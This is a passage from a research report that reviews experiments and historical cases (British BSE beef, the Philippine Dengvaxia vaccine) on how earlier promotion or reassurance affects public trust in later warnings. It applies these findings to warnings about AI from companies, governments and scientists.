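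Students rated the news agency's legitimacy slightly lower than the company's for the same slanted article (5.50 compared with 5.70). Most of the agency's loss was the extra credit that students gave it for being balanced. So a body that people expect to be neutral has more to lose from promotion, but may lose little more than its advantage over a company. De Vries expects the same pattern for other speakers, depending on whether people expect them to inform or to persuade. If so, a science ministry that joined a campaign for AI would risk more than an AI company would, provided that people already thought the ministry was neutral.

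### Whether promotion persuades

A campaign could also weaken later warnings by making people less worried, but the GM food experiments suggest that this is hard to do. Scholderer reviewed six studies that tried to influence attitudes through communication and concluded that consumers were "utterly resistant to persuasion." In one of them, Frewer and colleagues (1998) gave 240 British consumers the ten messages about the benefits of GM food that had been most persuasive in a pilot study. The participants became slightly less favorable toward GM food. However, few real opponents had volunteered, so most participants already liked GM food.

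In Peters (1998), about 400 German consumers thought aloud about newspaper articles and television features on gene technology. They had more negative thoughts than positive ones, and the more favorable the coverage, the more negative thoughts they had. Overall, their attitudes did not change. People who read or heard praise of the technology seem to have supplied the objections themselves.

Scholderer looked for signs of the same resistance in the four-country experiment. He reasoned that if people had argued against the material, their opinions should have become more consistent with one another. Instead, the material only made people's answers slightly more erratic. Many participants may have paid little attention to it, as people often do with advertising.

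The results for carbon capture, a less familiar technology, are a little more encouraging for promoters. Almost half of the students in de Vries's first experiment had never heard of it. Students who read only about its climate benefit rated it 6.25 on a nine-point scale, while those whose article mentioned both sides but stressed the groundwater danger rated it 4.55. Students who read a balanced article rated it 5.57, which was not reliably different from either. In the second experiment, slanting the article in favor of the technology had no detectable effect on attitudes. Still, the students most favorable to carbon capture had just read an article they found manipulative, so noticing the slant did not immediately turn them against the technology.

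In *How positive framing may fuel opposition to low-carbon technologies*, de Vries (2017) proposes a "boomerang model" in which promoting a technology later provokes opposition to it. Promoters describe the technology's climate benefits and neglect its safety risks. Over time, people come to see this as an attempt to manipulate them and feel they are losing their freedom to decide for themselves. They then oppose the technology to reassert that freedom. The experiments support the claim that slanted messages lead people to perceive manipulation. The later steps are predictions, and testing them would require following people for months.

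These experiments also provide little support for the affect heuristic's prediction that praising a technology's benefits makes it seem safer. The GM food materials changed neither perceived benefits nor perceived risks. *Competence‐Based and Integrity‐Based Trust as Predictors of Acceptance of Carbon Dioxide Capture* (Terwel, Harinck and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which students accepted carbon capture more readily when a competent organization supported it than when the same organization opposed it. The support increased acceptance by making the benefits seem larger, not by making the risks seem smaller. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers varied the organization's position and competence, not the amount of information students received about benefits. But it suggests that an advertisement about data center jobs could make AI more popular without much changing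 people's fears of it.

Terwel and colleagues' companion experiment varied the organization's integrity. When students thought the organization dishonest, they accepted carbon capture less if the organization supported it than if the organization opposed it. Here neither perceived risks nor perceived benefits explained the effect. Students seem to have refused to go along with an organization they distrusted, without concluding that it was wrong about the technology. If people treat AI companies the same way, a fall in public support for AI after a campaign would not necessarily mean that they had stopped believing the companies' warnings about its dangers.

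Promotional messages may not protect a technology against its critics, though promoters may also hope they will. In an experiment on renewable energy, which its researchers summarize in The Society Pages, any kind of negative reply canceled the effect of positive messages. These replies included claims that renewable energy was expensive or impractical. Conservatives and liberals reacted in the same way.

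This experiment resembles an AI campaign followed by a warning more closely than most of the others do, and it suggests that advertisements about benefits would give people little resistance to bad news. It is weaker evidence about campaigns that attack critics, because messages that only list advantages do not inoculate people by rebutting the critics' arguments. The criticisms also concerned cost and practicality, and people may weigh a warning of serious harm differently.

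### Hype and trust in science

A related worry is that scientists use up the public's trust by exaggerating what their research will achieve. Sobkowicz (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Below the Surface*. Researchers promise breakthroughs to win grants, and afterward the researcher, university and funding agency all benefit from declaring the project a success. Sobkowicz thinks practices like these are among several pressures slowly damaging science, and that it could collapse suddenly while the usual measures still look healthy.

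Some evidence supports parts of this. Sobkowicz cites research showing that scientists who lead projects overestimate what those projects will achieve. He also describes the European Union's goals of spending 3% of GDP on research and becoming the world's most competitive knowledge economy by 2010. Its progress reports remained upbeat as it missed both. His claim that nearly every funded project reports success has weaker support. It rests partly on his own requests to funding agencies for figures on failed projects. The agencies either said there were none or declined to provide figures.

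Sobkowicz asserts rather than demonstrates that exaggerated promises lead to lost trust. He acknowledges that people in wealthy democracies report fairly high trust in research as a whole, with pockets of distrust on particular subjects. Hype might have caused some of this distrust, but he also blames opponents who deliberately manufacture doubt. He calls the available data "too fragmentary" to show whether science is approaching a tipping point and says researchers have yet to develop indicators that could warn of one. His theory is hard to test because it holds that damage stays hidden until trust collapses, so high trust is about as consistent with it as low trust.

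An experiment could directly test whether hype reduces trust in later warnings. Researchers would show some people an exaggerated claim about a discovery and others a cautious one. Some weeks later, they would tell everyone that the discovery had produced little, and then present an unrelated scientific warning. If hype does reduce trust, the people who saw the exaggerated claim should believe the warning less than the others do.

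### One message from an invented company

Most of these experiments consisted of one short session. A real campaign reaches people for months, which gives them more chances to be persuaded or annoyed by its messages. A study that finds no effect from one brochure therefore cannot rule out gradual persuasion or the gradual loss of trust that de Vries predicts.

Many of the sponsors were also fictitious or unnamed. Participants knew nothing about the oil company, so they had to judge it by what they thought of oil companies in general. But people already have opinions about OpenAI and Meta, and one more advertisement may do little to change those opinions. Participants also knew who was speaking, whereas viewers of a paid influencer's post may learn who sponsored it only later, if at all. Being deceived about the source could damage trust more than any of the slanted articles did.

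The most important omission in the experiments on GM food and carbon capture is that participants did not receive a later warning. They rated only the message, the source or the technology. An experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues (2014), which Løhre and colleagues describe, combined promotion with bad news about the promoter. The researchers expected people to judge a company with a poor environmental record especially harshly if it had advertised itself as green. They found some support for this, but the company's record had a larger effect than its advertising.

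## Experiments on warnings from distrusted or inconsistent speakers

Other experiments, none of them about AI, focus on the later message. They test how people respond when a speaker argues against their own apparent interest, or when new information contradicts an earlier assurance. Together they weakly suggest that when a promoter issues a warning, people are more likely to accept it, while thinking less of the promoter, than to dismiss it.

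### Arguing against one's own interest

Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) in which a criminal who called for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. An AI executive who calls for limits on AI might also be persuasive, because both seem to argue against their own interests. But the executive's advantage is likely to be smaller, since making AI sound dangerous may help sell it, and the criminal had no such commercial motive.

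Wood cites this experiment among nine studies, published between 1942 and 1976, of speakers whose positions did not fit their background or situation. Listeners generally found these speakers more honest, sincere, expert, impartial and persuasive than speakers who said what people expected. The effect did not always appear. Wood suspects that some researchers failed to create the expectations they intended, since few asked listeners what they expected.

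Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) tested the explanation using the example of the mayoral candidate who wants a company to clean up its waste quickly. They described the dispute so that participants began with neutral opinions, then varied what they told participants about the candidate's past or his audience. He was more persuasive if he had worked with industry than with environmentalists. He was also more persuasive when he addressed the company's workers than environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

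Participants thought the candidate with the environmental past was sincere, but they also thought his past had distorted his view of the facts. So proving that AI executives believe their own warnings, as some of their defenders try to do, may not be enough to make the warnings convincing.

Koeske and Crano (1968), whose work Wood also describes, compared a predictable speaker with one about whom listeners had no expectations. The predictable speaker seemed slightly less credible but was equally persuasive. This suggests that a company that praises AI, as everyone expects it to, loses only a little credibility.

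The speakers in these experiments had not run a months-long campaign telling participants the opposite. Participants guessed what the candidate would say from his associates and his audience. The advantage of surprise may also be brief. Hovland and Weiss (1951) found in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* that people gradually forget where a claim came from, and if they forget who gave a warning, they also forget what made it surprising.

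### Whether people believe bad news more readily

Researchers have tested the two parts of the trust asymmetry hypothesis separately. Slovic and colleagues (1993) asked people to rate how good and bad news events at a large nuclear plant in their community would affect their trust. Bad events had a much greater effect than good ones, according to *Vulnerability or resilience?* (Zhu, Yao and Jiang, 2023). But people were predicting their own reactions, and the bad events may have been more dramatic.

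The other part, that people believe bad news more readily, matters more for whether they accept a warning. *Better Negative than Positive?* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001) reports three studies that support it. In the first, people trusted research that found a health risk more than research that found little risk. In the second, their confidence in the results rose with the size of the risk. In the third, they had more confidence in animal tests suggesting a food additive was harmful than in tests suggesting it was harmless.

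The preference for bad news in the first study did not depend on the credibility of the source. If the same is true of AI, people should find it easier to believe a company that reports a dangerous ability in its model than one that reports finding none, even if they distrust the company. Credibility would still matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate a trusted laboratory's all-clear 5 out of 10 for believability and its warning 7, and rate a distrusted company's all-clear 2 and its warning 4. The warning has the same 2-point advantage in both cases, but the company's warning is less believable than the laboratory's all-clear.

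*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, that examined whether established trust survives new information. The answer depended on both the type of news and people's initial trust. This fits the competing tendency that Eiser and White proposed.

The asymmetry does not always appear. Zhu and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that it has varied with the kind of hazard and with whether the information concerns a policy or an event. Their own experiments suggest that it also depends on whether people experience a bad outcome or only read about one.

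In the first experiment, 138 Chinese students could take a guaranteed ¥10 or gamble on getting either ¥15 or ¥8. Some believed a partner would choose between the two outcomes, so gambling meant trusting the partner, while others believed a random draw would decide. After learning how the first round had turned out, or would have turned out if they had not gambled, the students rated their willingness to gamble again on a nine-point scale.

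When a partner had treated students well, their willingness to gamble rose by an average of 0.40 points. When a partner had treated them badly, it fell by 1.32 points, about three times as much. The difference was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.050). Students who believed in the random draw showed no such pattern, and on average became slightly more willing to gamble after a bad draw. Bad treatment by a person seems to have affected students differently from bad luck.

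In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 148 students descriptions of outcomes instead of letting them experience those outcomes. Good and bad information then had similar effects on trust. Most people will read or hear about a serious AI danger without having suffered from it, so a warning may produce less asymmetry than an accident would. The experiment was very different from a public warning, though, because the students were deciding whether to trust a stranger with a few yuan and nobody was telling them about a danger.

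*Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* reports an experiment in which a control group of 16 people revised their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news. Among 19 people whom the researchers had put under acute threat, this difference disappeared because they took in more of the bad news. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a warning may have more effect on people who are already anxious.

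The conflict with Siegrist and Cvetkovich may exist because the studies measured different things. Someone can trust a study that finds a danger more than one that finds none, yet be slow to change their own beliefs in response. If so, a survey could show that people trust a warning about AI even though few have become more worried.

### Reassurance followed by worse news

Kreps and Kriner (2020) examined how people reacted on learning that the COVID-19 death toll was worse than an earlier estimate. People reacted badly, according to Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. But the experiment did not show whether a less confident estimate would have softened the reaction. Two experiments in late 2020 tested this with British participants and a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine.

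The first, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), asked 328 adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine on the news. Half read a confident announcement that put the vaccine's effectiveness at 60%, said there was "a very good chance" it would work for them, and promised that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The other half read that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions.

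Everyone then read that, a week later, the most reliable international research put effectiveness nearer to 40%. Participants rated their trust in the representative before and after this news. The two groups trusted the representative equally before the news, but afterwards those who had read the confident version were less trusting by 0.34 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who had read the cautious version would be more trusting than a randomly chosen person who had read the confident one about 60% of the time.

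Admitting uncertainty did not prevent the loss of trust. The researchers' test statistics imply that the cautious group lost a little over 60% as much trust as the confident group. One reason may be that both announcements turned out to be wrong, since 40% was well below even the cautious range. The announcements also differed in several ways, including the promise about restrictions, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

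Willingness to be vaccinated and belief that the vaccine worked also fell more in the confident group. The gap in willingness seems to have come partly from lower trust in the representative and partly from lower confidence in the vaccine. If the same holds for AI, a failed assurance could damage trust in both the promoter and the technology.

Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a larger and cleaner experiment with 2,165 people. Participants read a manufacturer's estimate of either how effective a vaccine was or how often it caused serious side effects. Some saw a single figure. Others saw the same figure with a range around it, and some of those also read why an exact estimate was impossible. Later in the survey, the manufacturer reported worse results from the vaccine's first months of use, at the pessimistic end of the range.

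Among people who had read about effectiveness, those who had seen a range were more willing to take the vaccine after the bad news than those who had seen a single figure. The result for side effects was similar but not quite statistically significant. People who had seen a range were also more likely to say they had expected the new results. However, seeing a range did little to stop the bad news from lowering their opinion of the vaccine's safety or effectiveness, whereas Batteux and colleagues had found that it helped somewhat for perceived effectiveness. Stedtnitz and colleagues did not measure whether the bad news changed trust in the manufacturer.

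Their experiment is the closest of these to a promoter warning about its own product, because the manufacturer gave both the good news and the bad. People accepted the bad news, but when the estimated rate of serious side effects rose from 2 to 6 in 10,000 people, perceived safety fell by an average of only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that the drop may have been small because both risks seemed tiny. Everyone who received the second figure had already heard the first, so the experiment cannot show whether the earlier reassurance weakened the effect of the bad news.

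Success in the two vaccine experiments also differs from success in issuing a warning. A vaccination program benefits if people take disappointing news calmly, but a government or company that warns about a dangerous AI system may need people to react. If it has mentioned the possibility in advance, people may trust it more but find the warning less alarming because they already half expected it.

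Research on other kinds of forecast is mixed. Batteux and colleagues describe one study in which, after a terrorist attack, people found intelligence forecasters more credible and less worthy of blame if they had acknowledged uncertainty. In a study of geological forecasts, confident and uncertain forecasters lost similar amounts of credibility when something unlikely happened. In a third study, investors blamed financial forecasters who had been wrong without acknowledging uncertainty and trusted them less, but did not withdraw their money. People might similarly stop trusting an AI company that had reassured them but keep using its chatbot.

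These results suggest that contradicting an earlier assurance reduces trust in a speaker. They need not conflict with the experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest, which suggest that an unexpected statement makes a speaker more persuasive. The criminal and the mayoral candidate in those experiments had apparent interests, but they had not told anyone that crime was harmless or the river was safe, so they had no failed predictions to explain.

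The studies also measured different outcomes. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken measured whether people changed their minds about the river, while Batteux and colleagues measured trust in the person who had been wrong. A company that promised for a year that its AI was safe and then announced that it was unsafe could persuade people of the danger and still lose their trust.

### Spillover to unrelated messages

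Distrust would be more harmful if it spread to people who had never promoted AI. *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information* (Rothman, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) reports the best available experiment on this. It tested whether contradictory health news makes people less receptive to later advice on other subjects, including advice that scientists agree on.

The researchers randomly divided 2,716 people from a sample of the general population into two groups and surveyed them three times. In the first two surveys, one group saw a series of health news stories and social media posts with conflicting information, while the other saw the same series without the conflict. In the third survey, everyone saw advertisements from existing health campaigns promoting behaviors that scientists agree are beneficial and that were unrelated to the earlier stories.

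Both groups read about the same subjects, so any difference between them must have come from the conflict, not the amount of health news. The ads were about something else, so people could not have rejected them simply by remembering an objection from the earlier stories. The ads also came in a separate survey, so the effect had to outlast the session in which people read the stories, which almost none of the other experiments required.

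People who had seen conflicting information resisted the unrelated ads more and thought less of the behaviors the ads recommended. Using a statistical model, the researchers attributed this to a "generalized backlash" against health recommendations and research as a whole. Because they randomly assigned who saw the conflicting information, the experiment shows that the conflict caused the resistance. The evidence that backlash was the reason is weaker, because the researchers measured backlash rather than randomly assigning it.

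The experiment supports the idea that a bad experience with expert information can affect how people respond to later expert information. But its participants had seen experts contradict each other, not discovered that a company was trying to sell them something. The closest parallel in AI is the public debate, in which one super PAC network presents AI as an opportunity and another campaigns for safeguards. A person who hears both for months might conclude that nobody knows anything about AI. Distrust of a promoter could spread to other speakers in a different way, or it might not spread at all.

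The final messages were also unlike most warnings about AI. They recommended behaviors that clear evidence supported, while experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The messages were more like warnings about dangers that experts agree on, such as a security flaw that people need to fix quickly.

A survey of people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines provides some weaker evidence of spillover. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 respondents reported that scientists' and politicians' communication about COVID-19 had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265, about 91% blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt that key information was missing, including information about harms and uncertainties. However, people cannot always identify what changed their minds, and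 these respondents were already hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines.

### What each kind of speaker should expect

Many people will probably believe a promoter that warns about its own technology. People's preference for findings of danger did not depend on the source's credibility, and the warning may be more persuasive because it is surprising, except to people who think fear helps sell AI. But the promoter will probably lose trust if it had confidently said the technology was safe.

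How persuasive a former employee's warning is probably depends on their old job. The candidate who had worked with industry was more persuasive about pollution than the one who had worked with environmentalists. A former head of sales at an AI company might therefore be more convincing about the dangers of AI than a former safety researcher, even if the researcher knew more. Neither the candidate nor the criminal had resigned to make his point, so the experiments cannot show how much leaving a well-paid job adds to a speaker's credibility.

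The evidence is most direct for governments, because Batteux and colleagues asked about a government representative. A minister who has confidently promoted AI should expect to lose more trust when bad news arrives than one who admitted uncertainty. But the bad news in that experiment came from international researchers, so it didn't test what happens when a minister announces the problem before anyone else does. People might think better of the minister, or they might take the announcement as proof that the government had been wrong. Participants also had little trust in the government's handling of COVID-19 to begin with, averaging 2.1 on a five-point scale, and a more trusted government might have more trust to lose.

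Warnings from independent scientists don't benefit from surprise as a promoter's do, because people expect scientists to report the dangers they find. They should still benefit from people's tendency to trust findings of harm more than findings of safety. The main threat to them in these experiments is that people grow tired of contradictory claims. Rothman and colleagues tested the effect of contradiction, so their result gives scientists more reason to worry about rival AI campaigns than about a single campaign that only praises AI.

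## Government reassurance before a warning: British beef and the dengue vaccine

In the COVID-19 vaccine experiments, people read an assurance and news that contradicted it in one sitting. The British public, by contrast, heard for years that beef was safe before ministers announced in 1996 that it had probably given people a fatal brain disease. In the Philippines, the government had been giving schoolchildren a new dengue vaccine for about a year and a half when its manufacturer warned that it could harm some of them. Both warnings had large, immediate effects, and officials then struggled to convince people of what was still safe.

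### British beef

Government scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in British cattle in 1986. Cattle caught this fatal brain disease from feed containing the remains of other cattle, and nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. The agriculture ministry dealt with the outbreak while looking after farmers' interests.

In 1989 an expert group led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers and officials relied on the first part for years and forgot the second. In 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a burger in front of television cameras. The gesture conveyed much more certainty than Southwood's group had.

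The Phillips Inquiry, an official investigation led by a judge, reported in 2000 that the government had not lied about BSE. Ministers and officials had believed the risk to people was remote and were anxious to prevent an alarmed overreaction. The inquiry still called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and concluded that people felt betrayed when the announcement came. It also found that officials had not explained to the people enforcing the safety rules, such as those meant to keep cattle brains and spinal cords out of food, how dangerous BSE might be.

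A promoter can therefore lose trust without lying. The ministers were sincere but wrong. In Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's terms, they had a knowledge bias rather than a reporting bias, but people who feel betrayed may not make that distinction.

Reassurance had not stopped people from worrying. Beef sales fell by 20% after a scare about five years before the announcement, then recovered within nine months, according to industry figures in The Independent. Arthur (1997) recalled in *Beef goes back on dinner table* that sales fell again in the autumn of 1995, after a former government medical adviser said he would not eat beef. That fall reached 17% before Christmas. The adviser's remark was probably not the only cause, but the fall suggests that a former insider could get a warning across while the government was still saying beef was safe.

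On March 20, 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal brain disorder, in ten relatively young people. Local authorities withdrew British beef from thousands of schools the next day, and the European Commission banned its export a week later (Connor, 1998, *Beef Ban Lifted*). McDonald's and Burger King also stopped using it.

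British beef consumption in the four weeks to April 7 was 20% lower than a year earlier, according to an industry survey quoted in Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 1996 vol 282 cc637-8W* (1996), part of the official record of Parliament. That period began nine days before the announcement, so the figure understates the initial reaction. Over the next three four-week periods, consumption was down 26%, 27% and 24%. In September, households were still buying 19% less beef than just before the announcement, according to figures in Hansard's *HC Deb 16 October 1996 vol 282 c930W* (1996), though some of that difference may be seasonal.

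The reaction was stronger in several countries whose governments had not spent years defending British beef. Demand reportedly fell by up to 70% in parts of the European Community, according to the FAO, the United Nations' food agency. German meat traders said sales had almost stopped, and Greek retail sales initially fell by almost 80%, according to European Sources Online. European Commission officials thought northern consumers had reacted much more strongly than southern ones, though farmers' representatives described severe problems in Portugal, Spain and Italy too.

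One possible explanation is that British reassurance had partly worked and left people harder to alarm. But many worried Britons had already cut back before March 1996, so they had less beef to give up. Some may also have wanted to support their own farmers. Marketing Week's *Beefy sales let meat industry off the hook* reported that the supermarket chain Asda banned foreign beef and hung Union Jacks in its stores. The European figures also come largely from trade bodies describing the first days of the crisis, whereas the British survey averaged over four weeks. Italian sales fell by about 30%, not much more than British ones.

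### How far beef recovered

Beef sales recovered more than the agriculture minister, Douglas Hogg, expected. When consumption was back to within 15% of normal, he told a trade lunch that there was "likely to be a permanent decline in beef eating," according to The Independent's *Beef sales 'never likely to make full recovery'*. But Arthur reported that sales in June 1997 were 0.6% higher than in June 1995. Burger King, McDonald's and schools had just gone back to British beef, so part of both the fall and the recovery came from decisions by a few large buyers. They may have been responding to their customers' fears or protecting themselves from blame.

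The total also hid a more lasting drop in the number of people buying beef. Marketing Week reported that the industry's own marketing body admitted fewer people were buying beef, but in larger amounts. Connor reported that by November 1998 just over half of British households regularly bought beef, about 10% fewer than a few years earlier. If a tenth of buyers leave and total sales stay the same, the remaining buyers must be buying about 11% more on average. Sales figures alone would therefore wrongly suggest that everyone had regained confidence.

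Sales are also an imperfect measure of whether people believed the warning. Even at the lowest point, Britons were eating about three-quarters as much beef as before. One woman told The Independent that she had tried to give up beef but missed it too much. People like her may have believed that beef could cause CJD but decided that their own risk was small, or that any harm was already done after years of eating it.

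By then, the case for reassurance was much stronger than it had been in 1990. Connor noted that when Dorrell spoke, Britain had the toughest BSE controls in Europe and the epidemic in cattle had already peaked. The people who gave up beef for good in 1996 had eaten it through the years when it was more dangerous. One harm of over-reassurance was that the government had lost some of its credibility by the time it had something more reassuring to report.

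### Trust in official advice after BSE

Smith, Young and Gibson were already surveying meat eaters in central Scotland when the announcement came. In *How now, mad‐cow?* (1999), they describe tracing 50 of these people and surveying them again within three days. The scare appeared to have reduced trust in sources of information, while people's faith in meat and in the measures to control the disease was ambivalent. Because the same people answered before and after, this is better evidence of a fall in trust than any later poll. But the group was small, and without a comparison group the survey cannot show how much of the fall came from the earlier reassurance and how much from the frightening news itself.

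Later surveys found very little trust in the government about BSE. In Northern Ireland in 1998, researchers asked people whose statement about the disease they would have most confidence in. According to ARK (2003), which publishes the region's social surveys, 43% chose university scientists, 18% chose scientists in the meat industry, 18% chose scientists in consumer organizations, and 7% chose government scientists. More than twice as many people chose the industry's scientists as the government's, even though the industry had an obvious interest in selling beef.

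This fits de Vries's suggestion that people punish a speaker they expected to be neutral more than one they expected to persuade. But each person could choose only one speaker, so the 93% who passed over government scientists did not necessarily distrust them. Northern Ireland's own reasons to distrust the British government probably do not explain the result, because Protestants were almost as unlikely as Catholics to choose a government scientist (8% and 5%). ARK reported that only 5% chose a government official in 2001, when a similar question offered a different list of speakers.

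A poll for the Cabinet Office found that most people doubted the government's honesty about food risks, including those of beef on the bone. Yet 86% of respondents had confidence in the food they ate, according to Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999). People evidently did not need to trust the government to feel safe eating. They may have relied on their own experience, on supermarkets or on knowing nobody who had become ill.

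The government had banned the sale of beef on the bone in December 1997 because of a small possible risk from BSE. This makes it a rare test of how people respond when a government that has wrongly reassured them later warns them about something else. However, the poll doesn't show why people were distrustful. Some may have suspected that the danger was greater than ministers admitted, and others that ministers were exaggerating a trivial risk to make up for their earlier mistake.

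In a pilot survey that mainly reached students, respondents trusted the European Union to tell the truth but not the British government, according to Faunalytics' *Influences On Behaviour Towards Food-Related Health Risks*, possibly because the EU did not seem to have a stake in British farming. Concern about the government's stake in farming helped lead Britain to create an independent Food Standards Agency in 2000.

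It is less clear whether the crisis damaged trust in official advice on other subjects. In another survey of students, the psychologist Neil Coulson found that those who worried about genetically modified (GM) food were less likely to trust government information after BSE (reported in Goddard, 1998, *BSE eroded faith in MPs*). The most important quality in a source was having been right in the past, which supports Eiser and White's idea that people keep track of a speaker's record. But work by Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl suggests that disliking GM food can itself make people distrust those who provide information about it.

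The pollster MORI carried out a larger survey for the University of East Anglia. About a third of people trusted the government at least a little to tell the truth about GM food (31%), climate change (32%) and radioactive waste (35%), according to Ipsos' *Trust In The Government Low*. If BSE had mainly damaged trust in official advice about food, the figure for GM food should have been clearly the lowest. Either the damage spread evenly or people already had little trust in the government, and we can't tell which without figures from before 1996. Two-thirds trusted university scientists on GM food, so any damage to trust in them was limited.

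The dispute over the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, is the best-known possible example of a delayed effect. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper, since retracted, that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Officials correctly insisted that the vaccine was safe, but uptake among young children in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. Parents who remembered the assurances about beef had a reason to doubt those about the vaccine.

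But years of news coverage of Wakefield's claim could have produced the same fall without BSE, and most parents still had their children vaccinated. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know whether parents who had lost trust over BSE were more likely to refuse the vaccine than similar parents who had not. In any case, some parents rejected an official reassurance and believed a false warning from a doctor outside the government.

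### The dengue vaccine

In 2015 the Philippines was among the ten countries with the most confidence in vaccines, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television coverage. In April 2016 its health department began giving Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine, to schoolchildren in the regions where the disease was worst. More than 830,000 children received at least one dose, and about 370,000 of them received all three.

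In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. There are four types of dengue virus. After a first infection, which is often mild, a person's antibodies can help a different type enter cells, so a second infection is more likely to be severe. In a child who has never had dengue, the vaccine can act like a first infection, and the child's first real infection may then act like a second.

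Sanofi's warning did not apply to most of the vaccinated children. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* cites an estimate that 80% to 85% of children in the program had already had dengue, which leaves roughly 125,000 to 165,000 who had not and were at increased risk. The vaccine gave the rest only partial protection, so some would still fall ill. But the public and the media widely blamed the vaccine for severe cases and deaths among vaccinated children, including cases it could not have caused.

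The fear was broader than the warning, but it was not unreasonable for an individual parent. The program had not tested children for past infection before vaccinating them, so most parents could not know which group their child was in. A child had a 15% to 20% chance of being in the endangered group, which is enough to worry a parent. If a vaccinated child then developed severe dengue, neither the parents nor their doctor could easily tell whether the vaccine was responsible.

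The fear was harder to justify when it spread to other vaccines, which had been in use for decades and did not carry this risk. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* compared surveys from before and after the scare and found a significant drop in the belief that vaccines in general are important, safe and effective. Confidence later rose but was still below its 2015 level when the study ended in 2019. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of people caring for young children in Cavite province, reports that parents also lost trust in the government.

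Vaccination rates fell too, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed. In 2019, the country had confirmed more than 31,000 measles cases and 415 deaths by mid-April. The scare was probably not the only reason vaccination rates fell. The Philippines has a decentralized health system and too few health workers, which made vaccines hard to deliver, according to *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*. Rates could fall because parents could not get to a clinic or found no vaccine there, even if they had not lost confidence in vaccines.

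### Politics and the media

A rival explanation is that Filipinos lost confidence mainly because of how politicians and journalists handled the warning. The school program began in the last months of Benigno Aquino III's presidency, and the warning came under his successor, Rodrigo Duterte, so politicians could use the vaccine against their opponents. The study of television coverage says the scare was "rapidly politicised" and that divisive or incorrect reports made it worse. If so, the same warning might have done much less damage in a country with calmer politics and news coverage.

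The health department may also have added to the alarm by suspending the program. According to the study of hospitalized cases, the suspension broke trust in the dengue vaccine and raised anxiety about vaccines in general. Parents could have taken it as an admission that the vaccine was dangerous for everyone. But the government had few good alternatives, because it could hardly keep giving children the vaccine without checking whether they had already had dengue.

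The surveys cannot separate these causes because they measured confidence in 2015 and again in 2018, and the promotion, the warning, the suspension and the political fight all happened between those dates. Confidence also fell sharply in Indonesia over the same period. The scare may have spread there, or Indonesians may have lost confidence for other reasons, which would mean that a fall of this kind can happen without a broken promise.

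The earlier promotion could also matter under the rival explanation. Politicians could accuse officials of endangering children because they had launched a large program with a new vaccine and assured parents that it would protect their children. If the health department had told parents at the start that the vaccine's effects on uninfected children were uncertain, its opponents would have had less to expose, and the department might also have vaccinated fewer children.

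The scare may also have affected the response to COVID-19. According to *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit*, the Singaporean doctor Hoe Nam Leong said that distrust of Dengvaxia had reduced uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines, Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam. The summary of his talk gives no figures. By 2020, though, Philippine confidence in vaccines seemed to be recovering, and the pandemic brought new reasons for suspicion, including a strict vaccine mandate.

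### Believing warnings and doubting reassurance

In both countries, people who had heard that the product was safe mostly seem to have believed the later warning that it was not. They were much less ready to believe what officials told them afterward. Filipino parents doubted vaccines unrelated to dengue, and some British households did not go back to beef even after it had become much safer.

The trust asymmetry hypothesis and the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule both predict this pattern. In that calculation, people believe a speaker they expect to hide problems when it admits one, but not when it says that all is well. If this is right, an AI company that has promoted its technology for years could still alert people to a danger, but it would have trouble convincing them later that it had fixed the problem or that its other systems were unaffected.

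Neither case clearly shows that reassurance failed. Beef sales recovered within 15 months and Philippine confidence partly recovered, so reassurance may have worked slowly. It may also have done nothing while people gradually stopped thinking about the danger. The cases also don't show that the earlier promises caused the later doubts. People might have been just as wary of beef if ministers had said from the beginning that the risk was uncertain.

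Both warnings were also clearly against the speaker's interest. The BSE crisis cost the British economy between £740 million and £980 million in its first year, according to a government-commissioned study that The Independent reported, and Sanofi was announcing that its new vaccine could harm children. People could not easily suspect the government or Sanofi of seeking publicity, as they do when AI companies describe how dangerous their models are. People could also act on the warnings by eating something else or refusing an injection, but they have no equally simple way to avoid an AI system that somebody else uses to attack a bank.

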